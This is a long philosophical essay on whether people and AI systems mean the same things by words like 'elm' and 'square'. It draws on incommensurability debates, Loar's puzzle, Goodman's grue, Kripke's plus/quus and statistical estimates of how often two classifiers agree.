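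Sankey (2009), in *Scientific realism and the semantic incommensurability thesis*, reports that nobody has seriously contested the conclusion. Kuhn and Feyerabend did question whether it applies, because they thought a change of theory often changes what words refer to. For example, "planet" applied to the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and to the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's.

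Sankey says that Kuhn and Feyerabend routinely inferred that a word's reference had changed because scientists had begun to describe its referent differently. That inference depends on the description theory of reference, and the example of Luke and Peano is a good reason to doubt that theory. If the history of a word's use determines its reference, scientists can revise nearly everything they believe about electrons and still be talking about electrons. Reference can still change, and "planet" is a convincing case in which it did, but we would lose the reason for thinking that it changes every time a theory does.

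### What follows when extensions match

Logicians can state the core of Scheffler's reply exactly. If a sentence contains only names, predicates, connectives such as "not", "and" and "if", and the quantifiers "every" and "some", then replacing a predicate in it with another that has the same extension never changes whether the sentence is true.

The proof starts with the smallest parts of the sentence. "Tree 7 is an elm" is true if tree 7 belongs to the extension of "elm", so replacing "elm" with another predicate that has the same extension doesn't change whether the sentence is true. When a connective joins sentences, the truth of the whole depends only on whether each part is true or false, which the replacement leaves unchanged. When a sentence begins with a quantifier, its truth depends only on which objects satisfy the clause that follows, and the replacement doesn't change those either.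 We can build a sentence of any length in these steps, so the replacement never changes whether it is true.

Suppose a chatbot has analysed photographs of a park and reports that every elm by the gate is diseased. In logical notation the report is

∀x((Ex ∧ Gx) → Dx),

or "for every tree x, if x is an elm and x is by the gate, then x is diseased". The chatbot goes by the bark. The forester who reads the report goes by the leaves, which have a lopsided base in elms. We assume that "elm" nonetheless has the same extension in both uses. Three trees stand by the gate: two infected elms and a healthy beech. Each elm satisfies both halves of the conditional. The beech fails the first half, and logicians count a conditional with a false first half as true. All three trees therefore pass, and the report is true. The forester's use of "elm" gives the same verdict on each tree, because all that the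 word contributes to the calculation is which trees are elms.

This works only if the other words also match, and if "every" covers the same trees for both. Suppose the chatbot's word "diseased" applies to any tree with yellow leaves, while the forester's applies only to infected trees. If one of the elms had turned yellow from drought, the report would be true as the chatbot uses the words but false as the forester uses them, even though they agree on which trees are elms.

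The match must also be exact, since a single disputed tree can determine whether a report is true. The result does not cover sentences about what someone believes or wants, because such a replacement can change whether they are true.

Sankey points out that two people can contradict each other even if the extensions of their terms only overlap. If I claim that all As are poisonous and you claim that no Bs are, we can't both be right if anything is both an A and a B. But overlap doesn't make every pair of claims conflict. If I claim only that some As are poisonous, the poisonous ones may not be Bs, so we may both be right.

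### Phlogiston and mass

The substitution result assumes that each word has one definite extension. Two well-known examples from the history of science put that in doubt.

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Sankey imagines someone introducing the word by pointing at a fire and naming whatever causes it. If oxygen causes fire, a purely causal theory implies that "phlogiston" refers to oxygen. Sankey rejects this because phlogiston does not exist, so the word should refer to nothing. He prefers a mixed theory, in which a description of the thing's causal role also helps to determine reference. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* develops another mixed theory for similar reasons. Theories based on descriptions can't explain how reference survives a change of theory, while critics of the causal theory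 say it makes reference too easy.

If "phlogiston" refers to nothing, its extension is the empty set, and every claim that some material contains phlogiston is false. A modern chemist can therefore disagree with a phlogiston chemist without sharing his concept. But "unicorn" has the same empty extension, so we could replace "phlogiston" with "unicorn" throughout a chemistry book without making any true statement false, even though the resulting book would be of little use.

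Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that different uses of one scientific term can refer to different things. Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned very brightly. The gas was oxygen, but he called it "dephlogisticated air" because he took it to be air without phlogiston. On Kitcher's view, Priestley referred to oxygen when he used the phrase for the gas in his vessel, and his report about the candles was true. He referred to nothing when he used the phrase for whatever remains after air loses its phlogiston. If Kitcher is right, we have to apply the substitution result to each use of a term separately, and a reader has to work out from the circumstances which kind of use a sentence contains.

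"Mass" raises a different problem. Newton's mass stays the same however fast a body moves. In relativity theory, two quantities could claim the name. A body's rest mass, *m*₀, does not depend on its speed *v*, but its relativistic mass does:

*m* = *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the rest mass. At the speed at which the earth goes round the sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion.

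Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing settles whether Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. Newtonians held that mass does not vary with speed, which is true of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is exactly true only of relativistic mass. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Field's view by saying that the word "partially refers" to both. On Field's account, a Newtonian's sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. If two cannonballs lie side by side and a Newtonian correctly reports that one has twice the mass of the other, the report is true on both readings, so a physicist today can accept it without deciding which quantity the Newtonian meant.

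Field's example suggests that reference becomes indefinite when several good candidates are close together. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, generalizes this to explain why reference seems stable in some cases and unstable in others. Mathematical functions lie close together in the space of possible meanings, so a slight change in a description picks out a different function. Cities lie far apart in that space, so Jews, Christians and Muslims refer to the same Jerusalem even though their descriptions of it rest on contradictory beliefs, because no other city nearby in the space fits what most of them believe.

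Norton's distinction is useful for everyday categories too. Each value of COREF's tolerance ε gives a slightly different category of squares, so two speakers could easily mean different ones. There are far fewer categories that "elm" could refer to. A forester and a chatbot could describe elms quite differently and still both mean elms, if the next closest kind of tree fits their beliefs much less well.

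### Categories that cut across each other

Kuhn's later work contains a stronger objection to relying on shared reference, partly because he conceded so much. He came to describe incommensurability as local, meaning that most words keep their meanings when a theory changes, and people can use those words to discuss the ones whose meanings have changed. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that Kuhn had meant this from the start, and quotes Kuhn praising the causal analysis of reference as "a great advance".

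Kuhn also accepted that speakers can identify the same kind of thing in different ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one ornithologist identifies ducks by their beaks and another by their tails. On Kuhn's later view, their terms for kinds refer to the same things as long as both sort animals into the same system of kinds, which he called a taxonomy. So he agreed that people can communicate without fully sharing concepts, and his objection was about people whose taxonomies differ.

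Under Kuhn's *no-overlap principle*, two kind terms in a taxonomy never partly overlap. Either nothing falls under both, as with "dog" and "cat", or one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog".

Ptolemy's planets were the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus removed the sun and the moon and added the earth, so the two categories overlap but neither includes the other. A follower of Copernicus who wanted to talk to a Ptolemaic astronomer might try to add the old category to his own vocabulary under a new name, say "p-planet". The no-overlap principle forbids this, because Mars would be both a planet and a p-planet.

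Kuhn's reason for the principle was that a kind term carries expectations about how its members behave. Planets are expected to go round the sun and p-planets round the earth, so anyone who adopted both terms with their expectations would expect Mars to do both. A speaker may therefore have no kind term with the same extension that they could substitute for the other's word, and no way to add one without disrupting the vocabulary they already have.

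Differences between human and AI categories therefore matter most when the categories only partly overlap, so that each includes things the other excludes. If a person and a chatbot disagree only about which birds are typical, "bird" can have the same extension for both. If one draws finer distinctions than the other, the finer categories can fit inside the broader ones. In Mizumoto and colleagues' results for "know how", Japanese speakers were more willing to apply the expression in the skiing story and English speakers in the singing story, so neither expression's extension seems to include the other's.

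But Kuhn's argument has a gap, because the principle restricts only kind terms, while the substitution result holds for any predicate, including a long phrase. A Copernican can describe Ptolemy's planets as the bodies that ancient astronomers saw moving against the fixed stars. That phrase picks out the same seven bodies without implying that they go round the earth. The Copernican can use it to restate a Ptolemaic report that three planets were visible last night, and the restatement will be true if the original was. It loses the Ptolemaic expectations, but its truth doesn't depend on them.

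How much this helps depends on whether such a phrase exists. A list would be enough for seven bodies, but for an open-ended category someone must find a condition that includes all the right things and nothing else, and the hearer may have no words for it. A chatbot's category could pose this problem if it depended on a mixture of features that people have never had a reason to name.

### Learning a language instead of translating it

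People may still be able to understand each other when no phrase in one person's language translates a term in the other's. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defends Kuhn and Feyerabend on this point against Hilary Putnam, who thought such understanding impossible. Putnam called it incoherent to claim that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length. But speakers can understand an expression if they know what it means, even if their own language lacks an expression with the same meaning, which translation would require. Children learn their first language without translating it from anything, and fully bilingual people can understand both languages without translating between them. So a historian can learn to use "planet" as Ptolemy did and keep that use separate from her own.

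Peter Achinstein objected that students of a new theory don't learn its words as infants do, since teachers explain most of them in words the students already know. Sankey agrees that learning a theory's vocabulary is a much smaller task than learning a whole language. The vocabularies of two rival theories are usually small parts of the same natural language, so speakers can use the rest of that language to compare them. They can say in ordinary English that Ptolemy's followers applied "planet" to the sun, and ask which Ptolemaic claims were true, even if no word in Copernicus's system means what Ptolemy's word meant.

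Sankey's reply works for a historian who knows that "planet" has had two uses. But a person reading a chatbot's report may have no reason to suspect that the chatbot uses a word differently than they do, because the word looks the same either way.

For many practical purposes, people can avoid the kind term. *Meta-incommensurability Revisited* (Cheon, 2014) distinguishes referring to a kind from referring to particular samples of it. Cheon argues that people need terms that refer to the same kinds to compare two theories statement by statement, but need only refer to some of the same individual things to compare predictions about a particular situation. A Ptolemaic and a Copernican astronomer can both point at Mars, predict where it will be in a month and check who was closer. Similarly, an instruction to water the third tree from the gate can succeed even if the gardener and the machine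 would sort trees differently.

Paul Hoyningen-Huene and colleagues, who defend Kuhn, raise a deeper objection. They argue that the appeal to reference assumes what is in dispute, that rival theories can both refer to a world independent of all theories. Sankey replies that arguing for incommensurability from the opposite assumption would be just as circular. Cheon thinks both sides exaggerate their differences, since they agree that people can compare incommensurable theories. The objection matters less in the park than in the philosophy of physics, because the forester and the chatbot's developers already accept that the trees are there and need to know only whether "elm" picks out the same ones.

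### Whether concepts could differ completely

Might an AI system have concepts so alien that none of its words correspond to ours? Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme wholly different from our own. He identified schemes with languages, or with sets of languages that people can translate into one another. A wholly different scheme would then be a language we could not translate at all.

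Davidson considered two explanations of what would make something a conceptual scheme. One is that it organises the world or our experience. But we can organise only something that has parts. To organise a closet, for example, we have to arrange the shoes and shirts in it. If a scheme arranges objects or experiences, we must be able to pick these out, and a language that arranges the same things will be much like ours.

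The other explanation is that a scheme fits the evidence. Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He then drew on the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth, on which a theory of truth for German must imply, for instance, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. To state that condition in English, we have to translate the German sentence. Davidson concluded that we can't understand truth for a language apart from translation, and so can't make sense of a largely true but untranslatable language.

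The last step is open to doubt. Scholars recognise ancient scripts as writing before anyone can read them, although a defender of Davidson would reply that the scholars expect to translate them if they find enough texts. Even if the argument is sound, it shows less about AI systems than it might appear to, because Davidson's schemes are languages. He did not argue that speakers who can translate each other's sentences must have similar internal representations. For example, COREF's "square" is easy to translate into English, but its rule for the word differed from the user's.

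Davidson allowed that a language may have a predicate whose extension no predicate in another language matches. We can recognise such a gap as long as it is local, because the two languages have enough other words for the same objects. This is close to Kuhn's later position, and it explains how we can describe the mismatch over "planet", because both astronomers can refer to the sun, the earth and Mars.

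It is harder to tell whether a partial difference is one of meaning or of belief. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but a yawl's shorter mast stands further back. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he had a clear view and has good eyesight, he more likely uses "yawl" for boats that you call ketches. Davidson recommends interpreting speakers as being right about most things, because we can't begin to understand someone without assuming a good deal of agreement. He adds that no evidence can force us to attribute a remaining difference to beliefs rather than concepts.

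When your companion admires a passing boat and calls it a yawl, it hardly matters whether he has mistaken the type of boat or uses the word differently from you, because you know which boat he means. It would matter if he asked you to buy him a yawl, because you would need to know what kind of boat he wanted.

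## Why shared reference may fall short

When your companion admires a passing yawl, you both know that you are looking at the same boat. But *The semantics of singular terms* (Loar, 1976) describes a conversation in which the speaker and hearer think of the same man without knowing it, and the hearer still seems to misunderstand.

Smith and Jones see the same man on the train every morning, and they have just been talking about him. A nearby television is showing an interview with him, but neither of them recognises him. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train, and so comes to believe, of the right man, that he is a stockbroker.

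Still, it seems that Jones has misunderstood. In *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference*, Onofri illustrates this by imagining how the conversation continues. Jones asks whether Smith can tell the man's job from what he reads on the train. Smith says that he was talking about the man in the interview and has no idea what the man on the train does for a living, and Jones apologises for the mix-up.

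Scheffler's reasoning implies that nothing has gone wrong, because the truth of Smith's sentence depends on which man "he" refers to, and Jones has picked out that man. If Jones has still missed something, understanding takes more than shared reference.

### True beliefs and knowledge

In *The Sense of Communication*, Heck (1995) starts by asking why people care whether they understand each other. One reason is that they get information from each other. A hearer who correctly identifies what a name refers to can't form a false belief by accepting a true statement, which looks like a good argument that only reference matters.

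Heck answers that people want knowledge from each other, and a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. Heck adds that if true beliefs were enough, it would also be enough for the hearer's belief to be *materially equivalent* to the speaker's, meaning that both are true or both are false. Communication would then succeed even if someone heard that elms lose their leaves in winter and responded by believing that Venus is a planet.

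Heck's main examples involve Eric Blair, who wrote under the name George Orwell. Suppose Tony doesn't know that Blair is Orwell. Alex says, "Eric Blair is Eric Blair," and Tony somehow comes to believe that George Orwell is Eric Blair. Tony's belief is true and concerns the right man, but she can't have learned it from such an uninformative remark.

Perhaps the hearer must also form a belief that she would express in the speaker's words. To test this, Heck imagines that Blair loses his memory and checks himself into a hospital, where Tony is now the doctor. She happens to name him "George Orwell". Alex, who isn't using Tony's name for the patient, says that George Orwell wrote *1984*, and Tony concludes that her patient wrote it. Her belief is about the right man and she would express it in Alex's words, but she has no good reason to hold it.

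The history of the name doesn't solve the problem either. Heck imagines a group of people who inherit the name "George Orwell" in the ordinary way but gradually build up a separate tradition about him, until nobody realises that the two traditions concern one man. Both uses trace back to the same original naming, so on Kripke's account they refer to the same man. But a hearer still can't gain knowledge by confusing the two traditions.

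Heck concludes that a hearer must at least *know* what the speaker's name refers to. Someone who has never heard that Blair is Orwell can know that a speaker is referring to Blair without knowing that she is referring to Orwell. So it matters how the hearer thinks of the man, although the hearer doesn't have to think of him exactly as the speaker does.

The argument assumes that anyone who understands a statement can learn from it. Heck doesn't defend this assumption directly, but argues that people who think only reference matters rely on it too. A critic could still say that Jones fully understood Smith but has poor grounds for his new belief, though that would still be a problem for anyone who has to rely on reports.

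### What Jones is missing

Loar's explanation was that Smith's way of thinking of the man is part of what Smith communicates. Later philosophers weakened this, requiring only that speaker and hearer think of the referent in similar ways. The weaker requirement fits the stockbroker case well, since thinking of someone as the man on television has little in common with thinking of him as the man on the train.

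Onofri argues that the requirement is too strict. In one of his cases, a hotel security guard sees on a blurred video that someone is following a guest. The guard texts the guest, "You are in danger," and the guest reads the message and leaves. Earlier, the guest had glanced at the same video and decided that the man being followed was someone else. The guard thinks of the guest as the man in the video. The guest does not think of himself that way, but he clearly understands the warning.

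In a second case, an admirer asks a man to pass a note to a novelist, not realising that the man is the novelist and writes under a pen name. The man agrees, to protect his secret. While the admirer is writing the note, the man develops amnesia and forgets both the pen name and the errand. The note says, "You are a great writer," and he assumes it is for him. It is about him, but he has misunderstood it. Onofri argues that the two parties' ways of thinking differ just as much here as in the hotel case, so this difference can't explain why one hearer understands and the other doesn't. The guard and the guest both think of the guest as the person receiving the message, but that can't explain it either, because the admirer and the novelist both think of the novelist in the same way.

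In 2014 Ray Buchanan proposed that, to understand a speaker, the hearer must recognise how the speaker intended him to identify the referent. Jones misunderstood Smith because Smith expected him to identify the referent from the interview on the television, but Jones relied on their earlier conversation. Valente (2020), in *Thinking Alike*, finds this proposal convincing because any theory of communication needs hearers to recognise speakers' intentions. Buchanan can therefore explain the misunderstanding without making ways of thinking part of what words mean.

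Buchanan also thought his account could handle a case that Loar's could not. Smith, who is forbidden to speak or write that day, draws a mountain to tell Jones that he wants to see a cowboy film called *Flat-top Mountain*. Jones mistakes the drawing for a cowboy hat but still works out which film Smith means. Buchanan could find no way of thinking about the film that Smith meant Jones to grasp and that Jones missed. Valente replies that a defender of Loar can easily supply one, since Smith's picture presents a mountain and Jones saw a hat. Valente still prefers Buchanan's account because it needs fewer assumptions.

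Onofri objects that Buchanan's account can't distinguish the hotel case from the note case. The guard can't have expected the guest to recognise himself in the video. If the guard expected the guest to realise only that the message was for whoever received it, the novelist realised the same about the note. Buchanan could answer that the guard meant the guest to rely on having received the text on his own phone, while the admirer thought he was giving the note to a messenger. That seems to me a real difference in what the two senders intended.

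Onofri himself holds that Jones has the right man but does not *know* that he does. He compares Jones to the people in Edmund Gettier's 1963 examples, who have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true only by luck. Onofri tests for this kind of luck by taking any mistaken belief the hearer has about who is who and asking whether the hearer would still have picked out the right person if that belief had been true. Jones mistakenly believes that the man on television is not the man on the train. If he had been right, Smith would have been talking about someone else, and Jones would have picked out the wrong man. Jones therefore fails the test, as does the novelist. The guest passes, because the guard's text would have been about him even if he had not been the man in the video.

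But Onofri admits that Loar's description allows Smith and Jones to have no opinion on whether there are two men. Suppose Jones hasn't noticed the television. He has no mistaken belief to which the test could apply, yet he misunderstands Smith just as badly. To explain this version of Loar's example, Onofri would need another condition for knowing the referent. He could add one, since he offers the test as only one such condition.

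Relational accounts look for a link between the two thoughts instead of something they have in common. *Coordination* (García-Carpintero, 2025) illustrates the link with one person's reasoning. Someone who accepts "Hesperus is bright" and "Hesperus is a planet" can immediately conclude that something is a bright planet. If the second sentence uses "Phosphorus", another name for Venus, they also need to know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Not every inference can need an extra premise like this, because the premise uses the names again, and connecting those uses would take more premises. Some uses must therefore already be *coordinated*. By Kit Fine's test, two uses are coordinated if nobody who understands them can sensibly ask whether they stand for the same thing. Smith could sensibly ask whether the man on television was the man on the train, so his two uses of "he" for them were not coordinated.

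Such a link does not require similarity, so it could connect the guard's "you" to the guest's "I". But people can treat two uses as linked when they shouldn't. In an example García-Carpintero discusses, Wally points at Udo and says that he needs a haircut. Zach, who is looking at someone else, means to agree and says, "He sure does." Jones similarly hears Smith's "he" as a continuation of their talk about the train. A relational account has to explain what makes a link between two people's uses correct. García-Carpintero, who counts his own view as Fregean, explains this partly by knowledge. He thinks that coordinated uses carry the presupposition that they stand for the same thing if they stand for anything, and that speakers are entitled to presuppose this only if they know it.

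### From names to general terms

These examples concern names and pronouns, and Onofri sets predicates aside. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes natural kind terms among the words that philosophers widely presume to refer, and García-Carpintero holds that coordination also applies to nouns, verbs and adjectives. None of these writers asks what happens when two speakers apply a general term to the same things under different conditions, so the three arguments below go beyond their work.

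Suppose every tile in a workshop is either perfectly square or at least twice as long as it is wide. An employee calls a tile square if its sides are equal. The workshop's computer program, like COREF, allows a tolerance, and calls a tile square if its length is at most 1.05 times its width. If each party's rule settles what its word applies to, then "square" has the same extension for both. By the substitution result, a plain report such as "every square tile is blue" is then either true for both or false for both.

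The substitution result does not cover sentences about belief, necessity or cause, and here the two can differ:

- Anna has measured one of the square tiles carelessly and thinks it is 102 mm long and 100 mm wide. "Anna believes that this tile is square" is false by the employee's rule and true by the program's.
- "A square tile must have equal sides" is true by the employee's rule. It is false by the program's, because someone could make a tile that measures 102 mm by 100 mm.
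- A square tile still fits its hole exactly after a quarter turn. "It fits because it is square" is true by the employee's rule, since equal sides explain the fit. Being within five per cent of equal does not explain it.

An externalist will point out that "elm" is a better case for shared reference than "square". If a forester and a chatbot both use "elm" for the same natural kind, the word applies to the same trees in every possible situation, however each identifies elms. Their statements about what an elm must be are then true or false together, and so, it seems, are their statements about what happens to a tree because it is an elm. Shared reference to a kind therefore guarantees more than an accidentally shared extension, though belief reports can still cause problems, as Heck's examples show for names.

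The second problem is that hearers draw different conclusions from the same report. Suppose the two bird-watchers who agree about which animals are birds, but disagree about which are typical, hear that a bird has got into the kitchen. The one who thinks first of robins opens a window, while the other, who thinks first of penguins after years in Antarctica, may look under the table. The report is equally true for both, and so is anything that follows logically from it and other truths of the same kind. But people act mostly on what they think is likely, and that depends partly on which birds they consider typical.

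Not every such difference should be called a failure of communication. Valente describes an experiment in which Dutch speakers coloured in the *arm* on a drawing of a body. Half stopped at the wrist and half continued to the fingertips. The two groups' concepts differ even in extension, but Valente thinks it extreme to conclude that the groups can't really disagree about arms. He suggests considering only the possibilities that are relevant to the conversation. Pagin's *When Does Communication Succeed?* similarly asks whether some differences between speakers' concepts don't matter, given what the context requires. If someone reports a broken arm and the break is at the elbow, the difference between the two groups doesn't matter. The bird-watchers' difference matters only if the speaker was relying on one of them to do something about the bird.

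The third problem arises with instructions. For a plain report, it is enough that both parties apply a word to the same things in the actual situation. But an instruction to make something depends on what the word applies to in the resulting situation, and agreement in the actual situation doesn't guarantee agreement there. Even if every animal so far has had both a heart and kidneys, an engineer can obey the instruction "make a creature with a heart" by making one that has no kidneys.

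In the workshop, the employee can safely tell the program to fetch a square tile, because every tile it might fetch counts as square by both his rule and the program's. If he tells it to cut a new one, it may cut the first tile on which they disagree, one that measures 104 mm by 100 mm and counts as square by its rule but not by his.

An extension includes future things as well as present ones, so if the program was going to cut a tile that the two of them would disagree about, "square" never had the same extension for them. Knowing this doesn't help the employee, because he can compare their answers only on tiles that already exist, and his instruction helps determine which tiles will exist later.

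If a gardener tells a machine to plant an elm and the machine can't tell an elm from a beech, it may plant a beech. An externalist can call this a mistake rather than a difference in meaning, but shared reference to a natural kind still doesn't ensure that the gardener gets the right tree.

### When both know that they think differently

Valente considers a version of Loar's case in which Smith and Jones both know that the man on television is the man on the train, and each knows that the other knows it. Smith points at the television and says, "That man is a stockbroker." Jones, who happens to be remembering the man on the train, doesn't notice the pointing and thinks Smith is reminding him of the train. He has again identified the right man in a way Smith did not intend. This time the misunderstanding hardly matters, because if Smith corrected him, Jones could reasonably reply that it is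 the same person.

Elmar Unnsteinsson takes this change in our judgement to show that the original trouble came from the false belief that there were two men. He suggests that such a belief can even prevent a speaker from referring to anyone in particular. Onofri objects that Jones would have understood Smith in the original case if he had seen Smith point at the television, even though both would still have believed there were two men. Whether Smith referred to the man would then depend on whether Jones was paying attention, which seems wrong.

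Valente keeps Buchanan's requirement that the hearer recognise the speaker's intention. To reconcile it with the new version, he uses the idea that people who learn that two men are the same person can link or merge what they know about them. If Jones has merged his information about the two men, there may be little difference between the thought he had and the one Smith wanted him to have.

Smith and Jones need to know that they are thinking of the same man. If they knew only that they might be thinking of him in different ways, Jones would have a reason to ask whom Smith meant, but he would not yet know the answer.

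For general terms, knowing that the extensions match helps, but it solves less of the problem. Suppose the employee knows both rules for "square" and that they agree on every tile in the workshop. When the program reports that tile 12 is square, he can now learn that its sides are equal, and his belief is not true by luck. When it gives a reason why a tile fits, he can interpret the explanation using the program's rule. He can also avoid drawing conclusions that depend on his own rule. But if he asks for a new square tile, the program may still cut one that he would reject.

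Knowing an identity helps Smith and Jones more than it helps in the "square" case because, on a widely held view, words such as "he" and "that man" keep the referent they have in a given use when we consider other possible situations. If Smith's "he" and Jones's "he" refer to the same man, they refer to the same man in every possible situation. The two rules for "square" match only because of the tiles that happen to be in stock, and they could give different answers for the next tile.

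Because the employee knows the program's rule, he can ask for a tile whose sides differ by no more than a tenth of a millimetre. If he knew only that its rule differed from his, he would know that his instruction was risky but not what to add to it.

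## Whether agreement on known cases extends to new ones

People can check whether two speakers share a word only by comparing how the speakers apply it to existing cases. "Elm" also applies to trees that nobody has looked at and trees that have not yet sprouted. If a forester and a chatbot agree on three hundred photographs, they have compared only a tiny part of what the word applies to, and that agreement alone does not establish whether they will agree on the next photograph.

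### Rules that fit every case so far

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and the word could stand for any of these. Seeing more rabbits won't help, because the local would say "Gavagai" on the same occasions whichever one it meant. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after deciding which local expression means "same", and that decision rests on similar guesses. Best (2015), in *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning*, quotes Quine's general conclusion that there could be rival translation manuals "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible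 with one another".

On Quine's view, even perfect agreement about when to use a word, in past and future cases, would not settle what the word stands for. Ostertag's problem about water and oxygen is similar. Someone who only wants to know whether there is a rabbit in the garden can ignore the difficulty.

Nelson Goodman's 1955 riddle illustrates how two speakers can agree on every known case and still disagree about new ones. A thing is "grue" if it is green and the date is before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and the date is later. Every emerald that anyone has examined was green, and therefore also grue. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) states that the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well until the date arrives. If one speaker applies "green" by the usual rule and another by the rule for "grue", they will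 agree about every emerald until the end of 2029 and disagree about all the green ones afterwards.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes Goodman's argument that the usual rule is simpler only relative to the language we use. Suppose "grue" means green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. People who grew up with these words would have to describe an ordinary emerald as grue until 2030 and bleen from then on, so our hypothesis would look complicated to them. Goodman thought we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in the way we classify things. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that this entrenchment could be a historical accident. If so, an AI system with a different history might have different entrenched categories.

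Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein extends the doubt to the speaker's own meaning. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both functions. The sceptic claims that nothing in your past behaviour or thoughts makes it true that you meant plus. If you say you were following a rule about counting, the sceptic asks what you meant by "count". Kripke argues that looking inside a calculator doesn't settle which function it computes either, because a calculator can malfunction, and we can't say that it has without assuming which function it is supposed to compute.

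Quine's and Goodman's arguments leave an observer unsure which extension a word has. Kripke's sceptic doubts that the speaker's past gave the word a definite extension at all. Most philosophers try to answer him, but the debate doesn't matter if the only question is whether the forester and the chatbot will give the same answer about the next tree.

People and AI systems also continue ordinary patterns differently. In an example from *CogGym* (2026), an unknown program has produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether it is likely to produce 41. Only two of the eleven people asked (18%) said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each said yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. *CogGym* explains that people hedge between a rule such as "odd numbers" and similarity to the numbers they have seen, which are all in the teens and thirties. The example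 shows that both sides can have a sensible way to continue from the same three numbers, but not how often they disagree, because the researchers chose it for its strong disagreement.

### What a run of agreements supports

A random sample allows a more precise conclusion. Suppose the forester and the chatbot disagree about a fraction *e* of the trees in a park. They agree about a randomly chosen tree with probability 1 − *e*. If someone chooses *n* trees independently, the probability that they agree about all of them is

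(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a person and an AI system disagreed about 1% of trees, they would agree about 300 in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 agreements in a row support, at 95% confidence, a disagreement rate below about 1%. After *n* agreements in a row, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trees.

The 95% means that a pair with a mismatch rate of 1% or more would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular pair has a 95% chance of a mismatch rate below 1%. A pair that passes can also still have mismatches. If the true rate is 0.5%, the pair will pass about 22% of the time, since 0.995³⁰⁰ is about 0.22. In a park of 10,000 trees, that pair would disagree on about 50 trees, and how much that matters depends on what people use the answers for.

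The calculation assumes that both parties' rules were fixed before anyone chose the trees. Suppose a developer tries *N* rules for the chatbot and keeps one that agrees with the forester on all 300. The probability that at least one rule with a mismatch rate of *e* or more passes the test is at most *N*(1 − *e*)ⁿ. This reasoning belongs to the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. If the developer considers every rule with a ten-bit description, up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, the 95% limit rises from about 1% to 3.3%. With twenty-bit descriptions it rises to 5.5%. The same number of agreements therefore supports a stronger conclusion when the developer had fewer rules to choose from. Goodman's point about simplicity also applies, because a rule with a short description in one language may need a long one in another.

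The problem is more serious when the new cases come from somewhere else. Suppose the forester and the chatbot agree about every mature tree but disagree about every sapling. If one tree in a thousand in the old park is a sapling, a random sample of 300 trees has about a 74% chance of showing no disagreement. But in a newly planted park where half the trees are saplings, they will disagree about half the trees. A larger sample from the old park would improve the estimate only for that park. Goodman's riddle is an extreme case, since a sample of emeralds examined before 2030 contains none examined later.

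*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar effect when people and language models labelled texts. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the average agreement between 13 models and a human labeller was about 0.89 on clear texts but 0.66 on texts on which people disagreed. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the labelling instructions rather than to errors by particular models. That seems fair, but a user who measured agreement on mostly clear texts would still expect too much agreement on ambiguous ones.

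### Why two learners might find the same categories

If the world made some categories much easier to find than others, two learners would have fewer to choose from, and a few agreements would be stronger evidence that they would agree on new cases. In papers from 1983 and 1984, the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are more *natural* than others because the things that have them really resemble one another. He thought that the perfectly natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of these. This gives an answer to Goodman, because the standard of simplicity comes from the world and not from the language people happen to speak.

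Lewis held that a word refers to the candidate that best combines naturalness with fit to how speakers use the word. The functions plus and quus fit your past answers equally well, but plus is more natural, so on his account your word "plus" refers to plus.

Even if Lewis is right, his account explains what a word refers to, not how a particular speaker will apply it. The man who counts beeches as elms, for example, applies "elm" to trees it doesn't refer to. The account also helps less with phrases like "tall tree", since a boundary at 20 metres is not obviously more natural than one at 21.

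In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) approach the problem mathematically, using two agents, Alice and Bob, who make probabilistic predictions. Both observe *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the bark and leaves of a tree. Each agent explains the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ with a *latent variable*, something the agent infers but does not observe, such as the tree's species. Alice's latent is Λ and Bob's is Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Λ is a function of Λ′, meaning that the value of Bob's variable always determines the value of hers.

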